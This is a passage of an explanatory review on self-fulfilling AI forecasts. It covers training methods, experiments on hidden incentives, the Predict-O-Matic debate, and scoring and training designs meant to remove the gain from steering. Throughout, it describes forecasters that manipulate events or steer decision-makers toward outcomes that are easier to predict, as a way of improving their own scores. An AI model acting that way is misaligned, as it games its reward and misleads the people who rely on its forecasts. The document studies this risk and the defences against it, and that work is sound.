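Small differences in these reactions can decide whether the feedback is positive or negative. Suppose a candidate leads by 520 votes to 480, and a more confident forecast keeps 2 percent of her supporters at home while 1 percent of her opponent's supporters switch to her. The first effect cuts her lead by about 10 votes. The second adds about 10, because each switch gives her a vote and takes one from her opponent, so the two almost cancel out.

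Measuring how election forecasts affect turnout takes a very large experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in turnout from 60 to 58 percent, researchers would need to show different forecasts to two groups of about 9,400 people each and then check who voted. The researchers would still miss any effect that works through conversation or campaign spending, since these depend on what the whole electorate has heard.

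## An AI trained to forecast: when does it learn to steer?

An AI forecaster may never learn to steer, even when steering would lower its loss. Training changes a model in response to differences in score, so the model can learn to steer only if those differences reflect the benefit of steering. Whether they do depends on where the outcomes come from and which forecasts the training procedure compares.

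### Four ways to train the same forecaster

Suppose the model produces a single probability p, training minimises the Brier loss, and the reaction function is the straight line f(p) = p* + b(p − p*). As before, w is the update weight.

A developer can train the model on a fixed archive of past events. These events ended before the model made any forecast, so their frequency, q, doesn't depend on p. Each training step moves the forecast from p to p + w(q − p), and training ends at q, which may be far from p*. If q is 0.5, p* is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the model will announce 0.5 after deployment, and the event will then happen 57 percent of the time.

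The developer can instead refit the model periodically to the outcomes that followed its latest forecasts. Each round replaces p with f(p), as in the lender example, and the forecast approaches p* if b is between −1 and 1.

A third method takes a gradient step after each outcome y, which is 1 or 0. It calculates how the loss (p − y)² would change if p changed slightly and y stayed the same. The forecast then moves by w(y − p), which is w(f(p) − p) on average, so it also ends at p*.

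In reinforcement learning, the model tries out different forecasts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the developer publishes each forecast and scores it on the event it influenced. As with the coin, a forecast can then score better by making the event easier to predict, not only by describing the odds better. On average, the forecast moves to

p + w(f(p) − p) + wb(p − 1/2)

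The last term, the reward for steering, moves the end point from p* to the steered report derived earlier for the coin. A developer who deploys several models on separate events and keeps the one with the best score selects for the same report.

The table uses p* = 0.6 and assumes that w is small enough for training to settle.

| Training arrangement | Average next forecast | End point, b = 0.3 | End point, b = −0.3 |
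|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed archive, q = 0.5 | p + w(q − p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Periodic retraining | p* + b(p − p*) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient steps with the outcome taken as given | p − w(1 − b)(p − p*) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on influenced outcomes | p − w(1 − b)(p − p*) + wb(p − 1/2) | 0.675 | 0.581 |

The last two methods are hard to tell apart early in training. With b = 0.3 and w = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.535, 0.558 and 0.573 under gradient steps, and to 0.535, 0.563 and 0.585 under reinforcement learning. The methods differ most when b is between 0.5 and 1. At b = 0.8, gradient steps still move the forecast to 0.6, but reinforcement learning moves it to 1 if it starts above 0.467 and to 0 if it starts below.

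Even where training rewards steering, the reward may be too small to detect. Suppose a developer deploys two models on separate events with positive feedback (b = 0.3), and one announces 0.6 while the other announces 0.675. The developer needs about 60,000 events per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in their average losses. With negative feedback (b = −0.3), comparing 0.6 with 0.581 takes about 395,000 events per model. Training is therefore much more likely to produce steering under positive feedback.

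### Treating the outcome as given

A stop-gradient makes a training procedure treat a quantity as constant when it calculates a slope, even if that quantity depends on the model's output. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson argue that a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient on the outcome's probability will settle only on self-confirming predictions. The argument later became part of the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

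With the outcome's probability held constant, the slope of the expected score is the miss, f(p) − p, times a factor that depends on the scoring rule. The factor is 2 for the Brier score and is never negative for a smooth proper rule. Where the factor is positive, the slope is zero only if f(p) = p, so between 0 and 1 training can stop only at a self-confirming prediction. Treutlein and Hudson also prove that if the slope of f at such a prediction is below 1, training that starts nearby and takes small enough steps converges to it.

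Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes treats each recorded outcome as a fixed number, so the gradient does not include the forecast's effect on the outcome. The same is true of what Armstrong calls a backwards-facing oracle, which trains on the average loss over all past outcomes. If its forecast converges to a value between 0 and 1, that value is self-confirming.

Treutlein and Hudson list training methods that lack this protection. Policy gradients, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, can estimate how changing the forecast changes the score, including through the forecast's effect on the outcome. Q-learning estimates the average score for each possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest, which is the steered one. A third method searches over training settings, such as the learning rate, and keeps those that produce the lowest total loss. This would favour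 settings that lead to steering, even if every training step treated the outcome as fixed.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this third route on very small systems. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a learning system's own behaviour causes in its data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

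In the first test, a learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. The feedback gain is zero because neither average moves, and the learner can benefit only by making the data less noisy.

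In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round. Constant cooperation therefore scores 0 per round, and constant defection loses half a point per round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect.

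The experiments compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests, but learners in large populations often failed them, especially when the intervals were short.

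Some learners failed even when selection happened after every step and so never measured longer-term reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current score. Q-learning failed in a similar way without any population. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future rewards. A learner can therefore behave as if future rewards mattered even when it is set to ignore them.

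They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the tests. But with ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20 percent of choices were still cooperative.

A third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and context swapping didn't prevent it. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that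 a training method can increase such drift, but gives little evidence of how much drift real recommenders cause.

### How forecasting language models learn

Most published methods for training language models to forecast use resolved questions, so these methods are versions of the fixed archive. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, and Jeen and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past yes-or-no questions. Both used reinforcement learning with the negative Brier loss as the reward. This training did not reward influence, because no forecast could change an outcome already on record.

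Newer systems also train the model to search for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, using the replayable environment *Forecast-Dojo* (2026). The model forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves, each time searching only news published by then. Training reduced its Brier score on held-out events from 0.731 to 0.626. The model sees newer articles on each later date, but none of them respond to its earlier forecasts.

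Some developers change the reward, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), where an 8-billion-parameter model gets a bonus on top of its Brier score when it answers an open-ended question correctly. On archived questions, the bonus only encourages the model to look for the right answer. If the model's answers could influence events, the bonus would also increase the reward for making the chosen answer come true.

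Other people's forecasts may still have influenced archived outcomes. For example, a candidate's supporters or a company's managers may have reacted to Polymarket's public prices. A model can learn from such records that forecasts affect events, but it gets no reward for using its own forecasts to affect them.

Live training could change this. Each evening for eight days, Han and colleagues had three small open models forecast 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The system stored the forecasts, looked up the outcomes a day later and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved. The procedure doesn't require anyone outside it to read the forecasts, and many of the questions are about outcomes that would be hard to influence, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The accompanying benchmark includes hog prices, but one day is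 too short for farmers to respond to a forecast by breeding more pigs.

The pipeline discards questions that have no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Over five days of observation, these averaged about 36 percent of questions. If someone published the forecasts and they influenced events, the forecaster could gain by making hard questions fail to resolve on time, much as Boeken and colleagues' traffic forecaster gained by sending drivers to the easier road.

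### When competing forecasts share an outcome

Even if the forecasts were published, live reinforcement learning would not necessarily reward steering. Han and colleagues sample four forecasts per question and train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each forecast's reward with the group's average. All four are scored against the same outcome, so a forecast that makes the event easier to predict helps the other three too.

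Suppose p* is 0.6, b is 0.3, and the model produces forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7. If the developer publishes 0.7, the event's probability is 0.63, and the expected Brier loss of the 0.7 forecast is 0.012 lower than that of the 0.5 forecast. If the developer publishes 0.5, the probability is 0.57, and the expected loss of the 0.7 forecast is 0.012 higher. If the developer chooses between them by coin toss, the two forecasts have the same average loss, so training does not push their average above 0.6.

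Now suppose the two forecasts go to different cities, each with its own event. The expected loss is 0.238 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5, so training favours the higher forecast. A developer who gives different versions of a model to different users and keeps the more accurate version makes this second kind of comparison. Han and colleagues, by contrast, compared their daily versions on the same 500 questions.

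Ye and colleagues analyse GRPO assuming that forecasts are independent of the shared outcome, which holds for an archive. The tie in the example doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a straight-line reaction and forecasts spread evenly around their average. A curved reaction could therefore leave some reward for steering.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, dramatises the disagreement about what training produces. In the story, a company has built a machine that predicts almost anything and learns from its errors. An intern worries that once people act on the machine's predictions, any of several predictions could come true if the machine made it, so the machine will have to choose between them.

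A mathematician in the story says that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what has happened. It doesn't search for the predictions that would score best, so the outputs might settle, go in circles or wander forever. An economist compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where parts gain influence by being right. A part that could both cause and predict a surprising event would gain influence at the expense of the others. Demski wrote the story to explore these possibilities and doesn't vouch for any one character's view.

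The mathematician's argument fits the stop-gradient result. The economist's argument depends on the competing parts being able to influence the training data, which they can't do if the data is a fixed archive. It becomes more plausible when training continues after deployment, since a part of the model could then gain influence through events it had helped to cause.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor need not recognise itself. It may learn that a machine called Predict-O-Matic exists and is usually right, but treat this machine like any other object. While it is calculating a forecast, that forecast is not part of its data, so it can't simply look up the forecast's effect. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who is about to write that a share is overvalued, realises that the column would lower the share's price, and looks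 for another column that would remain true after publication. Maxwell thinks a predictor would need extra machinery to make that check.

In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden objected that this depends on the data. He argued that if the machine learns from events that its predictions affected, training will select versions that find self-confirming predictions. He agreed that this probably won't happen if the machine learns from a fixed archive and developers then freeze it. Maxwell replied that the first case sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind.

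Vanessa Kosoy added a model in which feedback favours one prediction even though the learner treats outcomes as unaffected by its predictions. When the learner predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. It predicts each outcome as often as its past observations suggest. If it predicts A with frequency x, A happens with frequency 0.99x, so its predictions eventually converge to B.

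This is ordinary learning with a gain of 0.99, so it is extremely slow if the machine weights all past rounds equally, as the farmers did with past prices. Halving the expected frequency of A then takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as have already passed. If the machine instead retrains on only the latest large batch of data, halving takes 69 rounds.

### Steering that training never rewarded

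Maxwell and Finnveden expect a model to steer little if it is trained on an archive and then frozen. Others think a capable model might steer anyway, because training selects a general method of making predictions, and that method may work differently on new kinds of question.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in reply to Maxwell. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor, the model needs a description of how the predictor works, in addition to its own machinery for making predictions. Machine learning tends to favour simpler models, so the two may merge, which avoids storing the same information twice. The model would then represent its own forecast as one of the causes of the event. Maxwell replied that training data usually contain little about the model's inner workings, and that predicting one's own outputs is different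 from being self-aware.

Even if Hubinger is right, a model that recognises its influence could use this knowledge only to find p*. To steer, it would also need a tendency to prefer forecasts with better expected scores. Heitzig suggests that hidden goals, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict, could emerge when a model chooses among several self-confirming answers. Treutlein and Hudson caution that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions, even if training set the right incentives on every example.

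A commenter called Bunthut described how a belief about steering could confirm itself. Suppose a predictor has learned that "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself, makes self-fulfilling predictions that maximise the number of paperclips. Someone asks it whether their digital records will survive for a century. That depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on what the box predicts. To be accurate, the predictor works out what a paperclip-maximising box would predict and gives that answer, which makes its belief about the box true. The predictor doesn't need to have a goal of making paperclips, but it must first acquire this odd belief.

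The narrower view is better supported for forecasters trained only on archives, because the arithmetic shows that such training gives steering no advantage. But that arithmetic involves only one adjustable number. A language model has read about markets, bank runs and scoring rules, and may be able to work out the steered report the first time someone describes a reaction function to it.

### Evidence that could settle it

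Researchers could test archive-trained models on questions whose outcomes depend on the answer. For example, they could ask a model for a forecast p, telling it that a computer will then make the event happen with probability 0.42 + 0.3p. In a second version, the probability would be 0.78 − 0.3p. The self-confirming forecast is 0.6 in both versions, but a steering model would announce 0.675 in the first and 0.581 in the second.

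Testing a model under both positive and negative feedback distinguishes steering from overconfidence, which training can cause even when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The usual form of GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the forecast the model is trained toward. If the true probability is 0.6 and the model's forecasts cluster around 0.6, their formula gives a target of about 0.69. A model with this flaw would exaggerate under both kinds of feedback, whereas a steering model would exaggerate under positive feedback and hedge under negative feedback. A third version of the test, with the probability fixed at 0.6 whatever the model forecasts, would measure the overconfidence directly.

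The wording of the request matters too. If researchers ask a model to minimise its expected Brier loss, the steered report is the correct answer, so giving it only shows that the model can do the calculation. If the model steers when asked for an accurate probability, that would be much stronger evidence that it tends to steer. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the ability, so researchers should first check that the model can find the steered report when asked.

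A further experiment could train matched copies of a model, some on an archive of past events and some on outcomes that their own forecasts influenced, and then test both groups on unfamiliar kinds of event. If only the second group steered, even in more capable models, that would support the view that models learn to steer only when training rewards influence. If the archive-trained copies began to steer as their general ability increased, training on an archive would not be enough to rule out steering.

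## Designs that remove the gain from steering

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 if nobody reads a forecast of it, and 0.6 is the only self-confirming forecast. The feedback gain is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. A lone forecaster that minimizes its expected Brier loss announces 0.675 if this gain is 0.3 and 0.581 if it is −0.3. Researchers have proposed at least six designs that would remove the incentive for such misreports or make them harmless.

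### Reshaping the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper scoring rule could make the benefit of steering negligible.

For a smooth proper rule, let g(p) be how much better a forecast of p scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. A small misreport of size h costs about g′(p)h²/2 in expected score, where g′ is the slope of g. The best report then satisfies

report − truth = b × g(p)/g′(p)

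For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p − 1 and g′(p) is 2, which gives the earlier formula, b(p − 1/2). To shrink the error, the designer needs a rule where g′ is large compared with g. For the exponential rule g(p) = e^(Kp), g/g′ is 1/K at every probability, so the report is off by b/K. With K = 30, the forecaster reports 0.614 at a gain of 0.3 and 0.592 at −0.3, each one percentage point from the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable rule can make the error as small as desired if there are only two outcomes and the designer knows an upper limit on the slope.

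The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. With K = 30, the same small misreport lowers the expected score 148 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 26 billion times as much at 0.9 as at 0.1. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained this way might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with such small errors has stakes that vary exponentially. A designer willing to accept larger errors could use a smaller K. K = 6 is enough to limit the error to five percentage points at slopes up to 0.3, and the stakes then differ by a factor of about 120 between 0.1 and 0.9.

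With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as desired. Under any such rule, some reactions produce an error at least roughly proportional to the slope when the slope is small. For smooth rules, a contour map shows why. The possible forecasts fill a triangle, and an honest forecaster's expected score is a surface above it. The error stays small everywhere only if this surface curves upwards strongly in every direction relative to its steepness. Its contour lines then bend so tightly that they close into small loops around the lowest point, and such loops can't fill the triangle. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie along a line, so the score can rise faster and faster from one end to the other.

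These limits depend on the size of the slope, not its sign. But under strong positive feedback there may be several self-confirming forecasts, and the forecaster will still favour the highest or lowest.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking an AI about counterfactual worlds that its answer can't influence. One way to do this is for the operator to release or hide each forecast at random and score only the hidden ones.

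The event then has the same probability, s, in every case that counts, and the expected Brier loss is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The reaction function does not appear here, so the forecaster does best by announcing s however strongly people would react. This works for any number of outcomes and any proper scoring rule. But if the operator hides one forecast in a hundred, she learns from only one outcome in a hundred, and the people who wanted that forecast go without it. The design also requires people to behave, when a forecast is hidden, as if nobody had made one, but depositors who are used to a weekly reassurance might take its absence as bad news.

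Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads the forecast, even though whoever asks for it knows they will read it. In the example, the forecaster announces 0.5, and after people read it the event has a probability of 0.57 if the gain is 0.3 and 0.63 if it is −0.3. The error is larger under negative feedback, as it is for other forecasts that differ from p*.

How useful a counterfactual forecast is depends on the reader's decision. A school choosing which pupils to help may want to know who would drop out if no warning were given. A forecast of 50 percent "if nobody acts on this" is still correct after the school has acted. A depositor deciding whether to join a queue at the bank needs to know what other depositors will do after reading the same forecast in the newspaper, which a counterfactual forecast doesn't predict.

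### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also predict the outcome of each response people might make. Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half then leads to no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to one, so no single forecast is correct. But the forecaster can instead predict that an outbreak is certain without distancing and that it won't happen with distancing. Both forecasts are true whatever the policymakers do.

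Once the response is given, the outcome in this example no longer depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. For any given response, the predictor therefore gains nothing by steering, whether the original feedback was positive or negative. They prove that when we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response, and the response and outcome have no hidden common cause.

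This condition is hard to meet. People who read about an outbreak may stay at home before any government tells them to, so a forecast "without distancing" still affects the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the everyday example of a professor who asks which restaurant he will enjoy most. If the options don't specify the meal, a forecaster could influence what he orders by predicting that he won't enjoy it. The remedy is to describe the options in more detail. Hudson proves that a search by repeated halving can handle long lists, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

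Conditional forecasts leave a second way to steer, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose even though it can't change what follows a given response. Boeken and colleagues' traffic forecaster did this by giving a false forecast for the road that nobody then took. In other cases the forecaster gains by giving a false forecast for the response people do choose, even though that forecast will be tested. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.5 after response A and 0.25 after response B, and people choose B if its forecast is at least 0.3 and A otherwise. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities, people choose A and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it announces 0.3 for B, people choose B and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

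Boeken and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. If nothing restricts how forecasts affect the choice of response, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honesty, except trivial ones such as a constant payment. For any rule that rewards some correct forecasts more than others, there is a situation where every nearly correct forecast leads to a response whose outcome is hard to predict, while some false forecast leads to one whose outcome is easy to predict. They then describe two ways to avoid this problem.

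One design rewards the forecaster for good outcomes as well as for accuracy. Suppose a doctor picks whichever treatment has the higher forecast chance of success. Surgery succeeds half the time and a drug a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is scored only by Brier loss, it gains by understating surgery's chance of success so that the doctor picks the drug, whose result is easier to predict. Suppose instead that it receives 1 if the chosen treatment succeeds, plus 0.2 times (1 − its Brier loss). An honest forecaster then receives 0.65 on average, while one that steers the doctor to the drug receives at most about 0.41. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two treatments, here 0.25, so that the forecaster never gains by recommending the worse one.

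This approach requires the designer to know and write down what the decision-maker values, which Hudson points out is often difficult. It also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, so if the forecaster could affect how the hospital records success, it would have an incentive to do that.

The other way out is to charge only for inaccuracy. The Brier loss also includes the event's own uncertainty, and that is the part a steering forecaster reduces. Suppose two similar events follow the same forecast p and turn out independently, with results y₁ and y₂ coded as 1 or 0. Charge the forecaster

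(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

The expected penalty is (f(p) − p)², with no uncertainty term. Boeken and colleagues' estimator for the Brier score reduces to this product when there are two observations, and they prove that such unbiased estimates make honesty optimal. In the example with a gain of 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.0028 for announcing 0.675 and zero for announcing 0.6. The method doesn't require forecast-invariance, as long as a correct forecast exists. It does require repeated events, and matched pairs of elections or bank runs are rare.

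Detecting the penalty takes more data under positive feedback than under negative feedback of the same strength. Suppose p* is 0.5 and the forecaster announces 0.6. With a gain of −0.95, the expected penalty is 0.038, and about 400 pairs of events give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from zero. With a gain of 0.95, the expected penalty is 0.000025, and the same test takes roughly 700 million pairs. The expected penalty is also zero for every self-confirming forecast, so if there are several, it can't help to choose between them.

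### Competition between forecasters

With two or more forecasters, a decision-maker can remove the gain from steering without writing down her values. In Hudson's design, each forecaster predicts the result of every available action, the decision-maker picks an action, and each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores sum to zero. If steering makes the result easier to predict, every forecaster's accuracy rises equally, so no forecaster's score improves.

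Suppose both forecasters in the two-treatment example say that surgery succeeds 20 percent of the time, so the doctor chooses the drug. Both score zero. If one instead gives the true figure for surgery, 50 percent, and the doctor believes the more favourable forecast, she chooses surgery. The honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster gains 0.09.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this. Suppose all the forecasters know the true probabilities and the decision-maker believes the most favourable prediction for each action. Then in every equilibrium she takes her preferred action, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof uses the fact that everyone's expected score is zero in equilibrium, and rules out two kinds of lie:

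1. If someone oversells a bad action so that she chooses it, another forecaster can give the truth about that action without changing her choice, and gets a positive score.
2. If someone undersells the best action, another forecaster can give the truth about it. She then chooses that action, and the honest forecaster again gets a positive score.

Forecasts for the actions she rejects can remain somewhat inaccurate, since nobody tests them. If she sometimes chooses at random among the actions she finds acceptable, honest forecasts score best for all of those actions. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring has these properties among rules that treat all outcomes alike, so another symmetric rule is unlikely to produce honest forecasts by accident.

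The theorem is about conditional forecasts, but we can also work out what the same scoring does when forecasts affect the event directly. Suppose the public reacts to the average of two forecasts, the reaction is a straight line, and the forecasts are x and y away from p*. With Brier losses, the first forecaster's expected score is

(1 − b)(y² − x²)

If b is below 1, the first forecaster does best with x = 0 whatever the second one does. Both therefore announce 0.6 in the example, whether feedback is positive or negative. They do so even at gains between 0.5 and 1, where a lone forecaster would announce certainty.

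Curved reactions with strong positive feedback can restore the gain from steering. In the newspaper's bank example, suppose both forecasters announce a 0.9 probability of a run, which is self-confirming. If one switches to 0, the average forecast falls to 0.45 and the probability of a run falls to 0.41. The switcher's expected loss is then 0.41 and its rival's is 0.48, so the switcher gains. The lower risk of a run helps the bank, but the forecaster gains because the change in the public's behaviour makes its rival's forecast less accurate.

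Hudson tested the conditional version in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker was more likely to take actions with better predicted outcomes for her. Hudson deliberately included the effect of the predictions on her choice in the training signal. Without a safeguard, the model became very accurate about the actions she took, but its accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and her results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy rose on both measures and her results kept improving.

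In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the predictions' effect on the decision-maker's choice from the training signal. Zero-sum training with two different predictions from one model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the manipulation faster and further.

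The most doubtful assumption is that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose two forecasters both know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds a quarter of the time, but only one of them knows this, and the other puts B's chance at 70 percent. The decision-maker averages their forecasts and chooses the option with the higher average. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the average for B is 47.5 percent, so she chooses A and both forecasters score zero. If it says 31 percent instead, the average is 50.5 percent and she chooses B. The better-informed forecaster then has an expected score of about 0.20, so it gains by steering her towards the option its rival is more wrong about.

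Hudson acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet cover such differences in information. Two predictions from the same model should draw on similar information, and manipulation did not return in the experiments with randomly altered networks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments used eight actions in an artificial world, so they are weak evidence about forecasters that have read different reports on a real economy.

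### Training that ignores consequences

The designs so far change what the forecaster is scored on. Bengio and colleagues instead restrict how developers may train it. In their proposed Scientist AI, a predictor learns to estimate the probability of a statement, given a prior and a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor based on what its answers cause or are expected to cause. This forbids reinforcement learning on outcomes the predictor has influenced, and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after deployment. Later outcomes may enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

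The predictor must still learn that its answers have effects. It has to answer questions such as "If the newspaper announces 0.6, how likely is a run?", where the announcement is imposed from outside. Developers could set up small exercises in which predictions affect outcomes and add the results to the training data. In effect, the predictor estimates the reaction function, and no training signal passes back through the announcement, much as with a stop-gradient.

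A separate program then searches for a forecast that the predictor would still give after taking its announcement into account, and releases that forecast. In the example, it is 0.6 whether the feedback is positive or negative. If strong positive feedback leaves several such forecasts, the program makes the audited choice described earlier for the newspaper's bank. If no such forecast exists, as can happen when negative feedback includes a jump, the program can release the one that comes closest to meeting the condition.

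The same program can refuse to answer if the announcement would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set limit compared with saying nothing. Suppose a run on the newspaper's bank has a probability of 0.3 if nothing appears in print. Announcing 0.9 would raise the log-odds by about 3, while announcing 0.1 would lower them, so with a limit of 1 the program could announce only 0.1. This assumes that silence is the cautious option, which it may not be under negative feedback, because people who would have acted on a warning don't get one. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

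A capable predictor could learn to steer even if nobody rewards it for steering. One response is that if the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, training should too. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in this range is self-confirming, so rewarding accuracy doesn't limit steering within it. To steer the marker toward +5, a predictor would announce a high probability of moving right at both −3 and +3. But a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically and announces 0.7 at −3 must announce 0.3 at +3, so it can't steer toward +5 from both positions. It could still steer the marker toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image, so symmetry doesn't prevent all steering.

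Their second answer is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much even with the outside program in place. They sort predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

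probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because it only involves averaging over the bands. The bound is useful only if C and R are actually small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 turns each, and the predictor must misclassify all 10,000 turns as safe. The share of predictors that would do this depends on whether the errors are independent. If they were, and one predictor in a hundred made each error, the share would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors in a neural network are seldom independent. If one predictor in a hundred had failed to learn that a certain kind of flattery is dangerous, it might make all 10,000 errors at once, and the share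 would be nearer 10⁻². Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and argue that such a false belief would conflict with other things the predictor has learned, which training would penalise. That may be true of some false beliefs, but nobody has measured how many.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. This is also an assumption, which tests could disprove by finding many dangerous predictors but could not prove by finding none. The argument also requires that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the same program. It doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by missing data, and the proposal specifies only what some parts of the system, such as the processing of its training text, must do.

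The bound also leaves a gap for the feedback problem, because it covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single forecast can start a bank run, so protection against that has to come mostly from the outside program and the accuracy of the reaction function it uses.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig would remove the choice among self-confirming forecasts by having the system report a set of probabilities instead of one number. A fixed rule determines the set.

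Readers may act on all or any part of the set, C, so Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result. The empty subset is included; it stands for no answer and gives the baseline probability, 0.5 in the example. Several sets may meet this requirement, but there is always a smallest one, which the system reports.

The set of allowed answers starts with the baseline and grows by adding the reactions to every answer already in it. Suppose the system reports only intervals, and the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the values in it. With the reaction function f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, the baseline of 0.5 leads to 0.57, which leads to 0.591, then 0.597, and so on towards 0.6, so the system reports "between 0.5 and 0.6". Heitzig proves that for any continuous reaction function that never decreases as the forecast rises, the interval runs from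 the baseline to the self-confirming forecast that these steps approach.

If there are several self-confirming forecasts, the interval depends on the baseline. For the newspaper's bank, a baseline of 0.3 gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and a baseline of 0.7 gives one from 0.7 to 0.9. The first interval leaves out the possibility that everyone panics. Heitzig defends this omission because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps revising will never reach the other self-confirming forecast. He also offers a wider version that includes every self-confirming forecast. For the startup founder, this interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which is even-handed but gives her little information.

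If f decreases, the theorem about the interval from baseline to equilibrium doesn't apply, but the more general results do. A smallest self-consistent set still exists, it is never empty, and the outcome stays inside it whichever part of it readers act on. These results don't require f to be continuous either, so the method gives an answer even when no single forecast is correct. If f is continuous, the step-by-step construction also approaches the set.

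With f(p) = 0.78 − 0.3p, the baseline of 0.5 leads to 0.63, which leads to 0.591. That value and all later ones lie between the first two, so the system reports "between 0.5 and 0.63". The self-confirming forecast, p* = 0.6, is now inside the interval rather than at its end. Heitzig proves a result that covers this case when the outcome is a straight-line function of the middle of the reported range. The interval has to cover all the successive values, and it stops growing once a new value falls inside it. For a gain b between −1 and 0, its width is 1 − b times the distance from the baseline to p*. Under positive feedback with a gain below 1, the width is just that distance.

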